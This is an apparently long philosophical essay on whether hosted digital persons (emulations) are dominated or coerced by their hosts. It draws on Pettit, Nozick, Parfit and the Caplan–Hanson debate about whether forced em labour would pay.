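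Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, notes that the two definitions could reach the same verdicts either because they describe one phenomenon or because they describe two that usually occur together. Hosting makes it hard to tell whether the two do occur together, because estimating how often hosts interfere requires a record of past interference, and secret reading or rewinding may leave none. A liberal can answer that the bookkeeper may still be free even if no one can verify it.

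Small risks also add up over time. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the host will go bankrupt or change hands and leave her with an abusive successor, the chance of this happening within a century is about 63 percent. Kramer himself concludes that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress. Both sides therefore have reason to want curbs on hosts, though they would disagree about whether a host with an excellent record could be exempt.

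### Is domination the right complaint?

In a 2023 book that Pettit's paper answers, the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with slavery and similar relations. He thinks the central complaint is about standing beneath another person, which he calls subordination. As Pettit reads him, unequal power becomes subordination only if the stronger person exercises the power or welcomes having it, or if the weaker person responds with something like fear or gratitude. On this account, only individual people can subordinate one another, so a hosting company could not subordinate the bookkeeper, though one of its managers might.

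Kolodny also accuses republicans of objecting to mere possibilities, since their complaint about a kind master seems to be that he treats his slaves badly in some imaginary world. Pettit answers by distinguishing what is possible *for* an agent who can already interfere from the possibility *that* some agent will gain the power to interfere. The company with the administrator passwords already has that power, whereas a burglar who might steal them next year does not, so the bookkeeper should worry about the burglar only in proportion to how likely the theft is.

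The bookkeeper's case seems to favour Pettit if she does not know she is an emulation. She believes she works in an ordinary office, and she has no feelings about a host she has never heard of. If that host leaves her alone, she does not seem to be subordinate to anyone. Pettit would still count her as dominated, and he thinks someone who learns of such a power only afterwards will recognise that she was badly placed all along. Kolodny can still object to the deception, and he grants that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself.

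He also thinks inequalities of power matter less when they are brief, when they affect only part of life, and when the weaker person can easily escape them. Hosting meets none of these conditions by default, since it can last as long as the digital person exists and affect everything she does, and she needs the host's cooperation to leave.

### Any neighbour could kill you

Carter and Shnayderman point out that a passer-by could stab you with a kitchen knife, and that a man's wife could kill him while he naps. If the mere possibility of interference destroyed freedom, nobody would ever be free to do anything. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". Pettit answers that such attackers could not act with impunity, because they would face the police and the courts. Carter and Shnayderman accept that he can give this answer, but object that being stabbed makes you unfree whether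 or not the killer goes to prison. *Being Free, Feeling Free* goes further than Pettit, arguing that on a revised republican theory there can be domination even in the fear of very unlikely attacks by strangers.

If impunity is what counts, the neighbour and the host differ mainly in how likely their acts are to be discovered. When someone is killed, there is usually a body, and the victim stops turning up for work. If a host secretly starts a second copy of the bookkeeper, the original is still at her desk, so nobody has any reason to look for the copy.

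The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke looks instead at social standing. She imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery and mugs an elderly slaveholder. For a moment he has uncontrolled power, but law and custom still treat him as property. Similarly, a society might punish a thief who runs a stolen snapshot while upholding a hosting company's right to run snapshots of the emulations it owns. On Gädeke's account, that society's laws would dominate its digital persons even if every host were kind.

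### Could she leave, or sue?

The bookkeeper would depend less on her present host if she could easily move to a rival. Frank Lovett, another republican, argued in 2010 that someone who can easily leave a relationship is probably not dependent enough for domination. Competition would make hosts careful about prices and downtime, which customers can compare. It would do much less to prevent secret reading, because customers can't see which hosts do it. A host could also stall her move, or keep a copy of her when she left. And if every available home belongs to some host, she would still need a host wherever she moved. Nineteenth-century labour campaigners made the same point about workers who had to find a boss because a few people owned the land and tools.

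Law can check a power without abolishing it. A surgeon has great power over an unconscious patient, but we don't usually think that she dominates him. Other people are in the room, the hospital keeps notes, and another doctor can examine the scar afterwards. Some feminist philosophers argue that carers do not dominate the people they look after unless they abuse their power, which would mean that a kind host does not dominate a digital person either. Pettit disagrees. He thinks that even loving parents dominate their children unless the law protects the children. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need an equivalent of child-protection services.

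A law against reading or copying minds would be hard to enforce because violations are hard to detect. Fines deter a calculating host only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. If an illegal copy earns the host $10,000 and the authorities discover one such copy in a thousand, the fine has to be above $10 million. Such a law might therefore resemble the law that governs surgeons but provide far less protection.

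### Patients, passengers, tenants and prisoners

A host can end the bookkeeper without danger to itself. An airline crew could also kill all their passengers, who cannot leave during a flight. But the flight ends within hours, a second pilot sits in the cockpit, and the pilots would die in the crash too.

A patient on life support is in a position closer to the bookkeeper's, since he may need the machine indefinitely and cannot run it himself, though his relatives can visit and question the staff. The philosopher Tom O'Shea argues that the usual focus on interference overlooks how the power to withhold help can also leave sick people under someone's control. A company that stopped running the bookkeeper could say it had not interfered with her and had merely ended a service. The next section considers whether threatening to do so amounts to coercion.

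Landlords own homes that other people need, and some keep a key. Many legal systems restrict when landlords can enter or evict, and these rules could carry over to hosting quite well. However, a tenant who loses his flat still has his body and can walk to a friend's house, while a digital person can move elsewhere only if her host sends her state there.

Prisoners are the closest comparison to hosted persons. Guards control their movements, watch them and can open their letters, and Pettit lists the relation between warden and prisoner among those that law has to regulate. Bradley and Saad use the comparison for Emma, their imaginary emulation, whose confinement makes her less free even when she is not trying to escape. But a prisoner can pass a note to a visitor, go on hunger strike, and testify after release. Guards have to overpower him to beat him, and his cellmate may hear it.

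A digital person lacks much of this protection. A host can act on the bookkeeper unseen, then rewind her so that the only witness is gone. She cannot struggle, and the host needs no more strength to interfere with a thousand people than with one. A prisoner who resists one trick will be on his guard against the next, but the host can rewind the bookkeeper to before she learned to be wary. These features give the host no new motive for abuse, and a host could be more trustworthy than most landlords, but they matter because many human institutions depend on somebody noticing and complaining.

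### What the argument would demand

If the argument is sound, recruiting kinder hosts would not be enough. Hosted persons would need an effective check that binds the host whatever its character, including after a sale or a change of management. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people who do not know they have them. A check on hosts would have to work the same way, because the hosted person may never learn that she needed it. Later sections examine two candidates, ownership of the hardware and outside inspection.

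Republicans disagree about who must control the check on power. Lovett argued in his early work that publicly known and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the powerful write them. On that view, a code written by the hosting industry could help if independent judges enforced its ban on pausing anyone without a day's notice. But he accepted that apartheid might cease to be domination if officials stuck strictly to its rules. Pettit wants the people subject to a power to share control of it, which would mean giving digital persons a vote and access to the courts as well as good rules.

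Freedom as republicans understand it comes in degrees, so a partial check would still be worth having, but it could also carry risks. Requiring a host to log every access to the bookkeeper's state would create a new record of her life that someone could steal. A government able to look inside every host's machine could dominate both the hosts and the people they run, unless courts, elections and a right to leave limited its power.

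## When "work or be deleted" counts as coercion

Suppose the bookkeeper's host, which has never used its power over her, tells her to work through the weekend or be deleted. Most people would call that coercion. But employers make demands of the same form when they say "do your job or I'll fire you", and so do electricity companies when they tell customers to pay or be cut off. Telling these cases apart requires an account of what the bookkeeper could have expected, or had a right to, if the host had said nothing.

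### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most current work on the subject builds on "Coercion", an article that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition. One party coerces another out of an action when

- it aims to stop them from taking the action;
- it tells them that it will respond with something that makes the action less attractive than holding back;
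- they believe it; and
- they hold back, partly to make that response less likely.

Here the action is refusing the weekend's work and the response is deletion.

An ordinary offer has nearly the same structure as a threat, since a travel agent also tells customers they will get no holiday unless they pay. Nozick separated threats from offers by a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than this baseline, and refusing an offer does not. A robber makes a threat because people who keep their wallets normally stay unharmed, while a travel agent makes an offer because people who pay nothing normally get no holiday.

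But "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day, then one day promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. A host could create the same ambiguity by deleting all its workers every evening and then proposing to spare the bookkeeper if she stays late. Nozick resolved the ambiguity by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes both proposals threats.

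Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, the standard later account, relies mainly on the moral baseline. On his view, a proposal is a threat if the proposer says they will make the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, which often means violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if it also leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in.

### Deletion, free hosting and unpaid rent

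A host that deletes the bookkeeper for refusing a task makes her worse off than she would normally have been, because she was already running and would have kept running. Its best defence is that it is only firing her, and most people accept that employers may fire workers who shirk. But a fired human stays alive, and the host could end the bookkeeper's employment without deleting her by sending her state elsewhere or storing it. Storage would cost little if Hanson is right about how cheaply ems could archive themselves. If she has a right not to be erased, a host that says it will erase her for refusing is making a threat in Wertheimer's sense. If she has no such right, its defence is much stronger.

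The philosopher Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected to this reliance on rights. He pointed out that people who argue about whether a deal is coercive think they are arguing about freedom, but under a moral definition they must first settle who has which rights. This would be a serious problem with digital persons, since hosts and workers are likely to disagree about exactly those rights. Defenders of moral definitions reply, as Kiener sets out in *Coercion*, that their definitions explain why "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive while "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not, and why consent given under a wrongful threat does not count.

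Suppose a charity has hosted the bookkeeper free of charge for ten years, and tells her it will stop unless she does its accounts. Compared with the past ten years, she faces a loss. But if the charity never owed her hosting, she has no moral claim to more of it, and under Wertheimer's test this is an offer. Under Nozick's rule it is a threat, because she prefers the baseline on which the free hosting continues. Nozick also counted it as a threat when a drug dealer suddenly demands an unpleasant favour on top of his usual price.

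Zimmerman describes cases that support different answers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that if we judged a proposal by comparing it with what the proposer normally does, any shopkeeper who raised prices would count as a coercer. Yet a donor who threatens to end his yearly gifts to a college unless it admits more women does seem to be coercing the college, although he owes it nothing. For the bookkeeper, a lot depends on how the charity would stop hosting her. It would resemble the shopkeeper if it gave her a month's notice and released her state to another host, but if it simply wiped the machine, ending the gift would also delete her.

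In the third case, the bookkeeper is a tenant who can't pay her rent. Her host cuts off everyone who doesn't pay, as electricity companies do, and doesn't mind how she finds the money. By the usual baselines, this is ordinary commerce. But her situation also resembles that of workers who must take a bad job or starve. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson thought such workers were coerced because they had no real choice. Nozick thought they chose voluntarily so long as everyone who had narrowed their options had acted within their rights.

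Zimmerman's own answer depends on how the worker came to be desperate. He imagines that one factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job. The island's only other factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches him first and offers a job just as bad. Both jobs are better than starving, so both proposals are offers, and both exploit the man. But Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper actively prevented him from having something better.

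A host that charges high rent but lets its tenants leave is like the second factory owner, while one that refuses to transmit the bookkeeper's state, or blocks her letters to cheaper rivals, is like the kidnapper. This is so even if the host inherited the arrangement when it bought the data centre. On Zimmerman's account, a slave owner who did not do the original enslaving still coerces the slave if he prevents the slave from freeing himself. Zimmerman was also inclined to say that someone who secretly corners the market in penicillin coerces the patients who need it. By that reasoning, a company that bought up all available hosting would coerce its tenants through its prices alone.

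Joan McGregor goes further, arguing that it doesn't matter how the weaker party became weak. Coercion in a market requires only that the weaker party depends on the stronger one, and that the stronger one can influence whether some serious evil befalls the weaker and takes advantage of this. Under this definition, even a host that never blocked an exit could coerce a tenant who had nowhere else to go. McGregor's disagreement with Zimmerman is partly about the word "coercion", since he also thinks exploitation can be wrong, but it would affect policy. If Zimmerman is right, a law that guaranteed tenants the power to move would remove most of the coercion, while on McGregor's account, limits on rent might be needed too.

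A host may not need to make a proposal. Kiener notes that prisoners can come to feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks, including a favour the guard would happily go without. The bookkeeper might feel the same when her host politely asks if she is free on Saturday.

### What makes the threat work

A threat of deletion influences the bookkeeper only if the host can carry it out, she believes the host will, the host can tell whether she has obeyed, and she minds being deleted. Copying changes all four conditions.

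A host may be less able to carry out its threat to delete a digital person if another company holds a recent snapshot of her. The snapshot protects her only if that company would run it, and she may have to rely on her host to learn whether it would.

Copying lets a host lose less by carrying out the threat, which makes the threat easier to believe. A slave owner who killed a slave lost the slave, but a host that deletes a digital bookkeeper and restarts her from this morning's snapshot loses one day of work. The host can also delete one copy while another watches, then replace the deleted copy within hours.

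A snapshot often reduces the bookkeeper's loss from deletion by a different amount than the host's, because they value different things. If she learned her trade long ago, a snapshot from last year has nearly everything the host wants from her, but it lacks the friends she has made and whatever she has learned about the host since then.

The bookkeeper also has reason to doubt what she sees, because everything reaches her through the host's machine. The copy that vanished may have been paused, or may have been an animation. After a rewind, she forgets any earlier threats, including those the host carried out, so the host has to convince her from scratch each time.

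Nozick's definition also gives an odd result when a host repeats its threat. Most theorists follow him in thinking that coercion has to succeed. Suppose the host threatens a thousand instances from the same snapshot, deletes the 999 that refuse, and puts the last to work. On this view, it coerced only the last one. Other theorists treat coercion as a technique that can fail, which seems to fit this case better, since the host made the same threat to all thousand.

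Employers often struggle to tell whether a worker is doing her best, and copies help with this too. The economist Bryan Caplan, criticising Hanson's scenario on Econlib (2016), suggested that an employer could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and see what they achieve. It could then hold every other copy to that standard. If forty copies of the bookkeeper had finished the same accounts by noon, she could no longer plead that the work was unusually difficult. The next section covers whether such pressure would raise output overall.

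Finally, she has to care. Zimmerman writes the requirement as an inequality:

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

Here A is doing what the other party demands, T is the threatened consequence, u measures how good each outcome is for the person threatened, and n is a threshold that he doesn't think anyone can fix precisely. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" falls below the threshold, while "Your money or your life" is far above it. A threat of deletion could fall on either side, depending on what the person thinks she would lose.

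### Is deletion a death?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, not identity itself. Relation R consists of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. He added that the relation must have "the right cause", which on the most permissive reading can be any cause.

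Suppose the host saves the bookkeeper's state in the morning, deletes her in the evening, and restarts the saved state. The restarted instance shares nearly all of the deleted one's memories and plans, because both developed from the same snapshot, but nothing the deleted instance thought or did that day affected the restarted one. She has lost only a day if similarity through a common past is enough for survival, but she has lost everything if survival requires someone to continue from her state at deletion. The host could avoid this problem by saving her state when it stops her and resuming it later, which would make the deletion a pause. A threat to delete her is therefore a threat not to save her state, or never to run the saved state.

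Hanson's spurs see ending as forgetting. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* explains that, with a thousand other copies in the world, going to sleep and not waking up would feel like handing over to another version of oneself. It also describes an odd arrangement that this attitude allows, in which a thousand copies pool their retirement savings and all but one, chosen at random, disappear on the last day of work. Someone who thinks that any surviving copy is good enough would consider this an excellent pension, but someone who thinks that each instance is a separate person would see that each copy faces a 99.9 percent chance of death.

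Hanson's comparison with a forgotten evening works best for spurs that know from the start that they will last an hour. It is less comforting for a worker who has run for twenty years since her last snapshot. The word "choose" also matters. Someone who drinks too much at a party has chosen to drink, whereas the bookkeeper would forget because her host wanted to punish her.

Some of the copies Shulman describes accept deletion even though they may believe it really is death. He compares them to a soldier who would give her life for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. An owner who threatened to delete such a copy would achieve little, but might achieve a great deal by threatening her cause. Her consent also deserves some scrutiny, because an earlier copy may have arranged it. Shulman points out that an em who cares equally about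 all her future copies would want to train them to care equally about one another, which might lead later copies to accept deletion.

On the remaining view, each instance dies when it ends, even if a snapshot exists. The host can use a snapshot to start somebody very like the bookkeeper, as a twin would be, but the deleted instance has no more experiences. This view fits the thought that a person about to be deleted can reasonably be afraid even if she knows a copy will wake up tomorrow. But it has trouble explaining why moving a mind to a new machine should count as travel, as many people think it would, when stopping the mind and starting an identical state on the old machine an hour later counts as death. A defender could say that both are deaths, or that a person survives only by staying on the same hardware, but either answer is uncomfortable for minds that change machines often.

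These disagreements affect how far a threat excuses the person who gives in to it. Suppose the host tells the bookkeeper to falsify a client's accounts or be deleted. Kiener explains that a threat can be wrongful without being serious enough to excuse what its victim does. A threat to break someone's window, for example, would not excuse a killing. Most people would forgive the bookkeeper if deletion is death, but they might expect her to refuse if it erases only an afternoon of her memories.

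### Pain, and the right to end oneself

A host whose workers don't mind deletion might threaten them with pain instead. Caplan imagines employers telling every copy, "Perform at your potential or we'll inflict horrible pain on you." This threat doesn't depend on any view of identity, because an hour of agony is bad for whoever is having it, whether or not a copy survives. The pain also need not make the worker less useful, since the host can restore her from a snapshot taken before it. Hanson says poor ems "need not suffer" pain or unexpected death. Caplan had already asked, in an earlier exchange on Econlib (2016), why the ems' creators wouldn't threaten them with those things.

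Death limits how long a torturer can hurt a human, but a host can remove that limit by refusing to let a mind stop. Suppose a hosted bookkeeper values ending at 0, working on the host's terms at −5, and being punished for refusing at −100. If she can't end herself, she will work, because −5 is better than −100. If she can, she will choose to end, and the host will get nothing from her. To keep her working, it has to offer a life that she thinks is better than none. The right to end oneself therefore sets a minimum standard for working conditions, though a very low one.

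Hanson expects ems usually to have this right, and the rest of his scenario suggests why employers might accept it. An employer can replace an em for roughly the price of the hardware, so it gains little by keeping a miserable one running. People would probably also feel safer letting someone copy them if they knew that each copy could stop. Neither reason would restrain a thief, who can run a stolen snapshot without anyone's agreement, or a host that wants something only one particular mind can give.

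The right would also have to cover snapshots, or the host could restart the bookkeeper from one and make the same demand again. This should especially worry someone who finds deletion less frightening because her copies would survive. If she is right that she survives in her copies, she will be the one who wakes up when a snapshot is restarted, so suicide is less of an escape for her.

### Refusing in advance

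Another defence is to make threats ineffective. If a host knows that the bookkeeper will never give in, it gains nothing by threatening her, and it loses a worker if it carries out the threat. Humans find such resolve hard to prove. A digital person might find it easier, because a host can run copies of her to test it, although the copies would have to live through the threats. A reputation for refusing would also protect every other copy from the same snapshot, though the instance that refuses risks deletion.

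*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a story posted online in 2015 by an author known as DataPacRat, takes the form of a 2040 user guide. Its narrator, LoadBear, died in 2028 and became an em nine years later. To reduce the chance that every copy of him is deleted, he lets anyone download and run his initial state on certain conditions. Nobody may torture him or saddle him with an unreasonable debt for his own creation, and he must have a fair chance to pay that debt off or go free. He must have uncensored contact with at least one outside party from a list that includes the Canadian government. Nobody may edit or rewind him without his consent, because he regards returning to an earlier state as much the same as being killed. An owner who tires of him should pause him and store his state, which costs about $200 at the story's prices, compared with $2,000 in electricity to run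 him for a subjective year.

In return he promises to work. He gives owners two reasons to keep their side of the bargain. He has no incentive to cooperate if they cut him off, and anyone who ran him secretly would eventually have to delete him to keep the secret, and could face charges of kidnapping or murder. If the owners break the terms, he considers himself free and will try to move to another server.

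Despite its name, the Instrument falls some way short of a promise never to give in. LoadBear says that a copy controlled by an owner who seems insane would rank survival first and dignity low. He also mentions copies who went through humiliating periods of service and later met to share tips. This is understandable, but the document is public, so a cruel owner could read it and conclude that threats will work. A stricter commitment would require copies to refuse even when refusal was certain to be fatal.

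Rewinding undermines a promise that depends on what the host has done. LoadBear stops cooperating once an owner breaks the terms, but after a rewind he wouldn't remember the breach. A flat refusal to work under threat does better because it is restored with the snapshot, but it still has to survive the repeated attempts that rewinding allows. The author's notes for the story mention enemies who secretly run LoadBears to develop "Groundhog Day attacks" against them. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the host should expect to spend c/p before the bookkeeper gives in. Firm resolve protects her by making p so small that c/p exceeds what her compliance is worth. But the host can save the state in which she gave in and start every later shift from it, spreading the cost of breaking her once over thousands of copies.

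Outside contact helps with this. LoadBears are supposed to check in with a network of other copies. Of the 2,569 copies the network knew about, 182 had missed their appointments and were presumed or confirmed to have been paused or deleted. The host can't rewind the network's records, so a missed appointment gives the other copies a reason to go looking. But the records don't cover copies that a host started in secret. A host could also impersonate the outside party, and the passwords LoadBear once devised for recognising himself wouldn't prevent this, because they are public along with the rest of his initial state.

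Editing is a more basic problem than threats, because a host that can rewrite the bookkeeper's resolve can end her refusal without threatening her. In the story, technicians can alter moods and sensations but have no known way to edit an em's beliefs or memories directly. A trafficking ring tries to create LoadBears who won't report its crimes, fails, and leaves twenty damaged survivors. But Slate Star Codex suggests that even crude tweaks could act like much stronger psychiatric drugs, and that employers might end up controlling the reward centres of their workers' brains.

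Even a refusal that nobody could break or edit away would give the bookkeeper only limited protection. Caplan expects employers to select docile personalities before they make copies, and a host that learned of her policy could run someone else. She would avoid the threat, which is perhaps what she wanted, but the work would go to minds that give in.

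## Whether forced labour would pay in an economy of emulations

A host that forces an emulated bookkeeper to work by threatening her may still lose money. Guarding her costs something, frightened people hide their mistakes, and a rival that pays its bookkeepers might get better accounts for the same price. In 2016 the economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued for months on their blogs about whether forced labour would be profitable in an economy of emulations, and that October they debated each other at the Soho Forum. Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves. Hanson accepted that some might be, but saw no good reason to expect it of most.

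### Caplan's case

Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps in July, after Hanson complained that he had only waved towards the literature on slavery. They ran roughly as follows:

1. Most humans would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect ems either.
2. Humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide them, and slavery would be available.
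3. Those barriers aside, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of what each worker can do, especially if the owner can pick docile personalities beforehand.
4. Copying removes the ignorance. An owner can test a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives and hold all the others to the results.
5. Nothing would later undo this, because kinder treatment would cost more and more as the economy grew, and docile ems would not organise a revolt.

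The step about ignorance assumes that an owner loses by punishing slaves who can't produce more. On Econlib, Caplan imagined an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile. The owner would have to kill nine in ten. An owner who can't tell laziness from inability therefore does better with modest quotas and some rewards, and Caplan thinks this is why artisans and city slaves were treated better than field hands. Copies of one person have the same ability, so if one can meet a quota, presumably all can.

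Using copies to set a performance standard is most effective for routine jobs. If forty copies of a bookkeeper each close the books of a similar small firm, the host learns how long such a job takes. But if the host gives all forty the task it needs done, the work is finished before the host has a standard to threaten anyone with. Earlier results are also a poor guide to a new task, such as tracing a client's missing cash. Good information also helps employers who use no force, since they can offer the bookkeeper a price per job only slightly above the least she would accept.

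Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious. Assuming they would not be, he calls his scenario a great outcome, with humans rich and safe and nobody suffering. A reader who thinks ems would be persons could accept his prediction and still be horrified by it.

### Four ways to control a worker

Caplan wrote the five steps in reply to *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's review of the economics of slavery on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights and distinguishes four common ways of dividing them.

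Under "full control" the owner holds all of them and uses pain to force particular actions, as owners did on galleys and in cotton fields. The bookkeeper's host would dictate each entry and hurt her when she worked too slowly. Under "mixed control" she would decide how to do the accounts, rarely suffer pain, and keep some income or status. Household slaves and slaves in jobs that needed judgement often lived this way, and some eventually bought their freedom. Hanson remarks that free people sell the same package for short periods when they take ordinary jobs, and that the main difference is how easily they can leave.

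The "debt" package lets an emulation choose her job and home as long as she repays a loan. In a "ransom", she and her friends buy back the rights, often with money from a lender who is better placed to motivate her.

The most productive arrangement depends on the work. Hanson thinks full control suited plantations, where slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain even though their lives were worse. But he expects most em jobs to be complex, and for complex jobs he thinks debt or mixed control would be about as productive with free workers as with slaves, so "Debt should be good enough." His argument does not depend on slaves being scarce, since he says that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job in which slavery was efficient.

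Robin Hanson had put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South, and suggested that owners might not have turned slaves into debtors because credit markets failed. The economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected the figure in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), writing that slaves made up between 25 percent (Tennessee) and 57 percent (South Carolina) of a Southern state's population. Hansen also replied that well-developed credit markets had helped planters buy slaves. If so, good credit markets are not enough to make owners replace slavery with debt. Forced labour could employ more than half of a state's people where it suited the crop.

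The debt package also assumes that the debtor can go elsewhere. If the bookkeeper owes money to the company that runs her and can't move to another host, she is closer to mixed control by Hanson's test, which is how easily a worker can change jobs. Hanson lists several trends that discourage slavery, including stronger states and more complicated work, and only two that favour it, easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape. A mind running on somebody else's machine is about as easy to monitor and confine as a worker can be.

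### Stalin's nuclear scientists

Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it is a poor motivator for skilled work. Caplan replied on Econlib that employers avoid pain because free workers would quit. He wrote that rulers used pain freely where quitting meant death, and that even the physicists who built Stalin's atomic bomb feared execution if they took too long.

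Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that neither Stalin's nor Hitler's slaves were known for being productive. He said the large literature on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical labour. He thought ems were best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan countered that this literature is about people who can quit. He said the labour camps produced little because their main purpose was to crush enemies, whereas Stalin wanted a bomb from his physicists and soon got one. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson remarked that Caplan called one example powerful while conceding that Soviet and Nazi slaves usually produced little.

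The Soviet atomic bomb shows that frightened people can do very difficult work, but it is unclear whether fear made them faster. American physicists who could resign had built the first bomb in about three years, and spies had passed its design to Moscow before Stalin's physicists finished theirs in 1949. The Soviet physicists also had to decide for themselves how to solve their problems, so their position was nearer to mixed control than to full control. This fits Hanson's account of which package suits complex work, though it also suggests that an owner can give workers discretion while threatening them with death.

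Fear can do damage that output figures don't show at first. A reader commenting on one of Caplan's Econlib posts described employing a man on work release who could not risk disagreeing with his boss, because any complaint could send him back to prison. The man did better work later as a free employee. An emulated bookkeeper under threat of deletion has a similar reason to hide errors.

There is little experimental evidence on this. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) added threats or offers of tips to the prompts of several language models and found no significant effect on average scores in two sets of hard exam questions. But nobody could carry out the threats, and nothing suggests that the models feared them, so the result is weak evidence about how threats would affect a person who can remember being hurt.

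### How much an owner could take

Hanson's other main argument is that an em would have little worth taking. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he says that "slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence". The economist Evsey Domar made the same point about peasants in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). When a population grows until a free worker earns only enough to live on, hiring one costs little more than keeping a slave, and the free worker is probably less trouble and more productive. Owning people becomes pointless, so "they become free provided they stay poor".

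The argument is easy to check with numbers. An owner's profit on one forced worker is

(1 − d)·q − h − k

where q is the value of what a free worker would produce, d is the share of output lost by using force, h is the cost of running the worker and k is the cost of guarding her. Employers who compete for free workers pay them nearly all of q and roughly break even, so force is attractive only if this profit is above zero.

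Suppose that running the bookkeeper for a month costs 100, guarding her costs 3, and force reduces her output by 3 percent. If a free bookkeeper produces 105, the owner gets 101.85, spends 103 and loses about 1. If a free bookkeeper produces 400, the owner gets 388 and gains 285. These results agree with Domar, who expected an owner to free his slaves only when free workers' advantage in net output exceeds the gap between a free wage and a slave's subsistence. When output is 105, the advantage, including the saving on guards, is about 6 and the gap is 5, so the condition is met. When output is 400, the advantage is 15 and the gap is 300, so it is not.

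Caplan would dispute the assumption that force lowers output. The owner's profit under other assumptions, with running and guarding costs unchanged, is as follows.

| Free worker's output | Force cuts output by 20% | Force cuts output by 3% | Force raises output by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | −19 | −1.2 | 12.5 |
| 110 | −15 | 3.7 | 18 |
| 200 | 57 | 91 | 117 |
| 400 | 217 | 285 | 337 |

Forced labour is profitable when workers produce twice what they cost, even if coercion reduces their output by a fifth. When they produce barely more than they cost, its profitability depends on whether fear makes them better or worse at their jobs.

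Hanson's range for wages, up to about four times running costs, covers the whole table, so his forecast does not identify which row applies. In 2016 a reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog asked whether he meant 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence. A commenter who apologised for not having been clearer, and so was apparently Hanson, guessed in reply that 10 percent was typical, with variation between individuals. At 10 percent, the owner in the example above makes a small profit, which disappears if force cuts output by more than about 6 percent.

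Such thin margins are sensitive to small changes. One reader of *The Future of Slavery* suggested that an owner could raise a single em under harsh punishment, copy it, and only pretend that the copies would suffer the same. That would spread most of the cost of intimidation over all the copies. If it brought the guarding cost close to zero, the loss of 1 at an output of 105 would become a gain of nearly 2. Another commenter on the post pointed out that even a slight customer preference for free labour would make forced labour less profitable. In this example, the gain would disappear if customers could tell who had kept the accounts and paid 2 percent more for the work of free bookkeepers.

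#### Why wages might stay above running costs

A commenter on a later Overcoming Bias post argued that wages must fall to the cost of hardware. Any em about to lose its machine would accept slightly less than a copy of itself was earning, and no contract between the copies would prevent this, because an em facing death has little to lose by breaking a promise. Hanson answered that a clan of copies has to pay for training and marketing, so it would let members take jobs only if they handed over part of their wages. Clans that failed to enforce such contracts would go bankrupt.

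If wages only just cover the cost of running an em, free ems live on the edge of deletion, but hardly anyone would profit from owning them. If wages are somewhat higher, as Hanson expects, free ems live a little better and are more worth stealing. An owner who has paid to train a bookkeeper needs some of the extra income to recover that cost, while a thief with a stolen copy of a trained bookkeeper keeps it all.

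In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson thinks that letting wages fall to near subsistence would protect ems better than a minimum wage or a limit on copying. If running an em costs $10 a year and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to copy ems secretly and torture them into working. Finding those copies might require inspecting every object that could contain a computer. With wages near subsistence, a free em would be about as poor as a slave, but she could still quit, which might matter a great deal to her.

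He also argues that poverty need not push ems into slavery as it sometimes pushed humans, because a poor em can run more slowly and stay free. This works well for an em with savings, who can slow down until the interest covers the rent. It gives little relief to a worker whose pay doesn't cover her costs, because at half speed the bookkeeper's monthly rent roughly halves, but so does the work she finishes.

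### Scarce workers and closed exits

Low wages protect ems from forced labour only after wages have fallen. An owner would therefore profit most from forced labour in the early years, while hardware was still cheap compared with wages, or wherever something kept ems scarce.

Domar's theory of serfdom concerns scarce labour. He argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together. If land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so landowners must pay them nearly everything they produce. Even if the landowners own all the land, they still bid against one another for workers. Once the government stops the peasants from moving, the bidding ends, and each landowner can keep whatever his peasants produce above subsistence. Domar had Russia in mind, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. In between, conquests along the Volga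 opened up better soil, peasants left the old estates, and landowners competed fiercely for those who remained.

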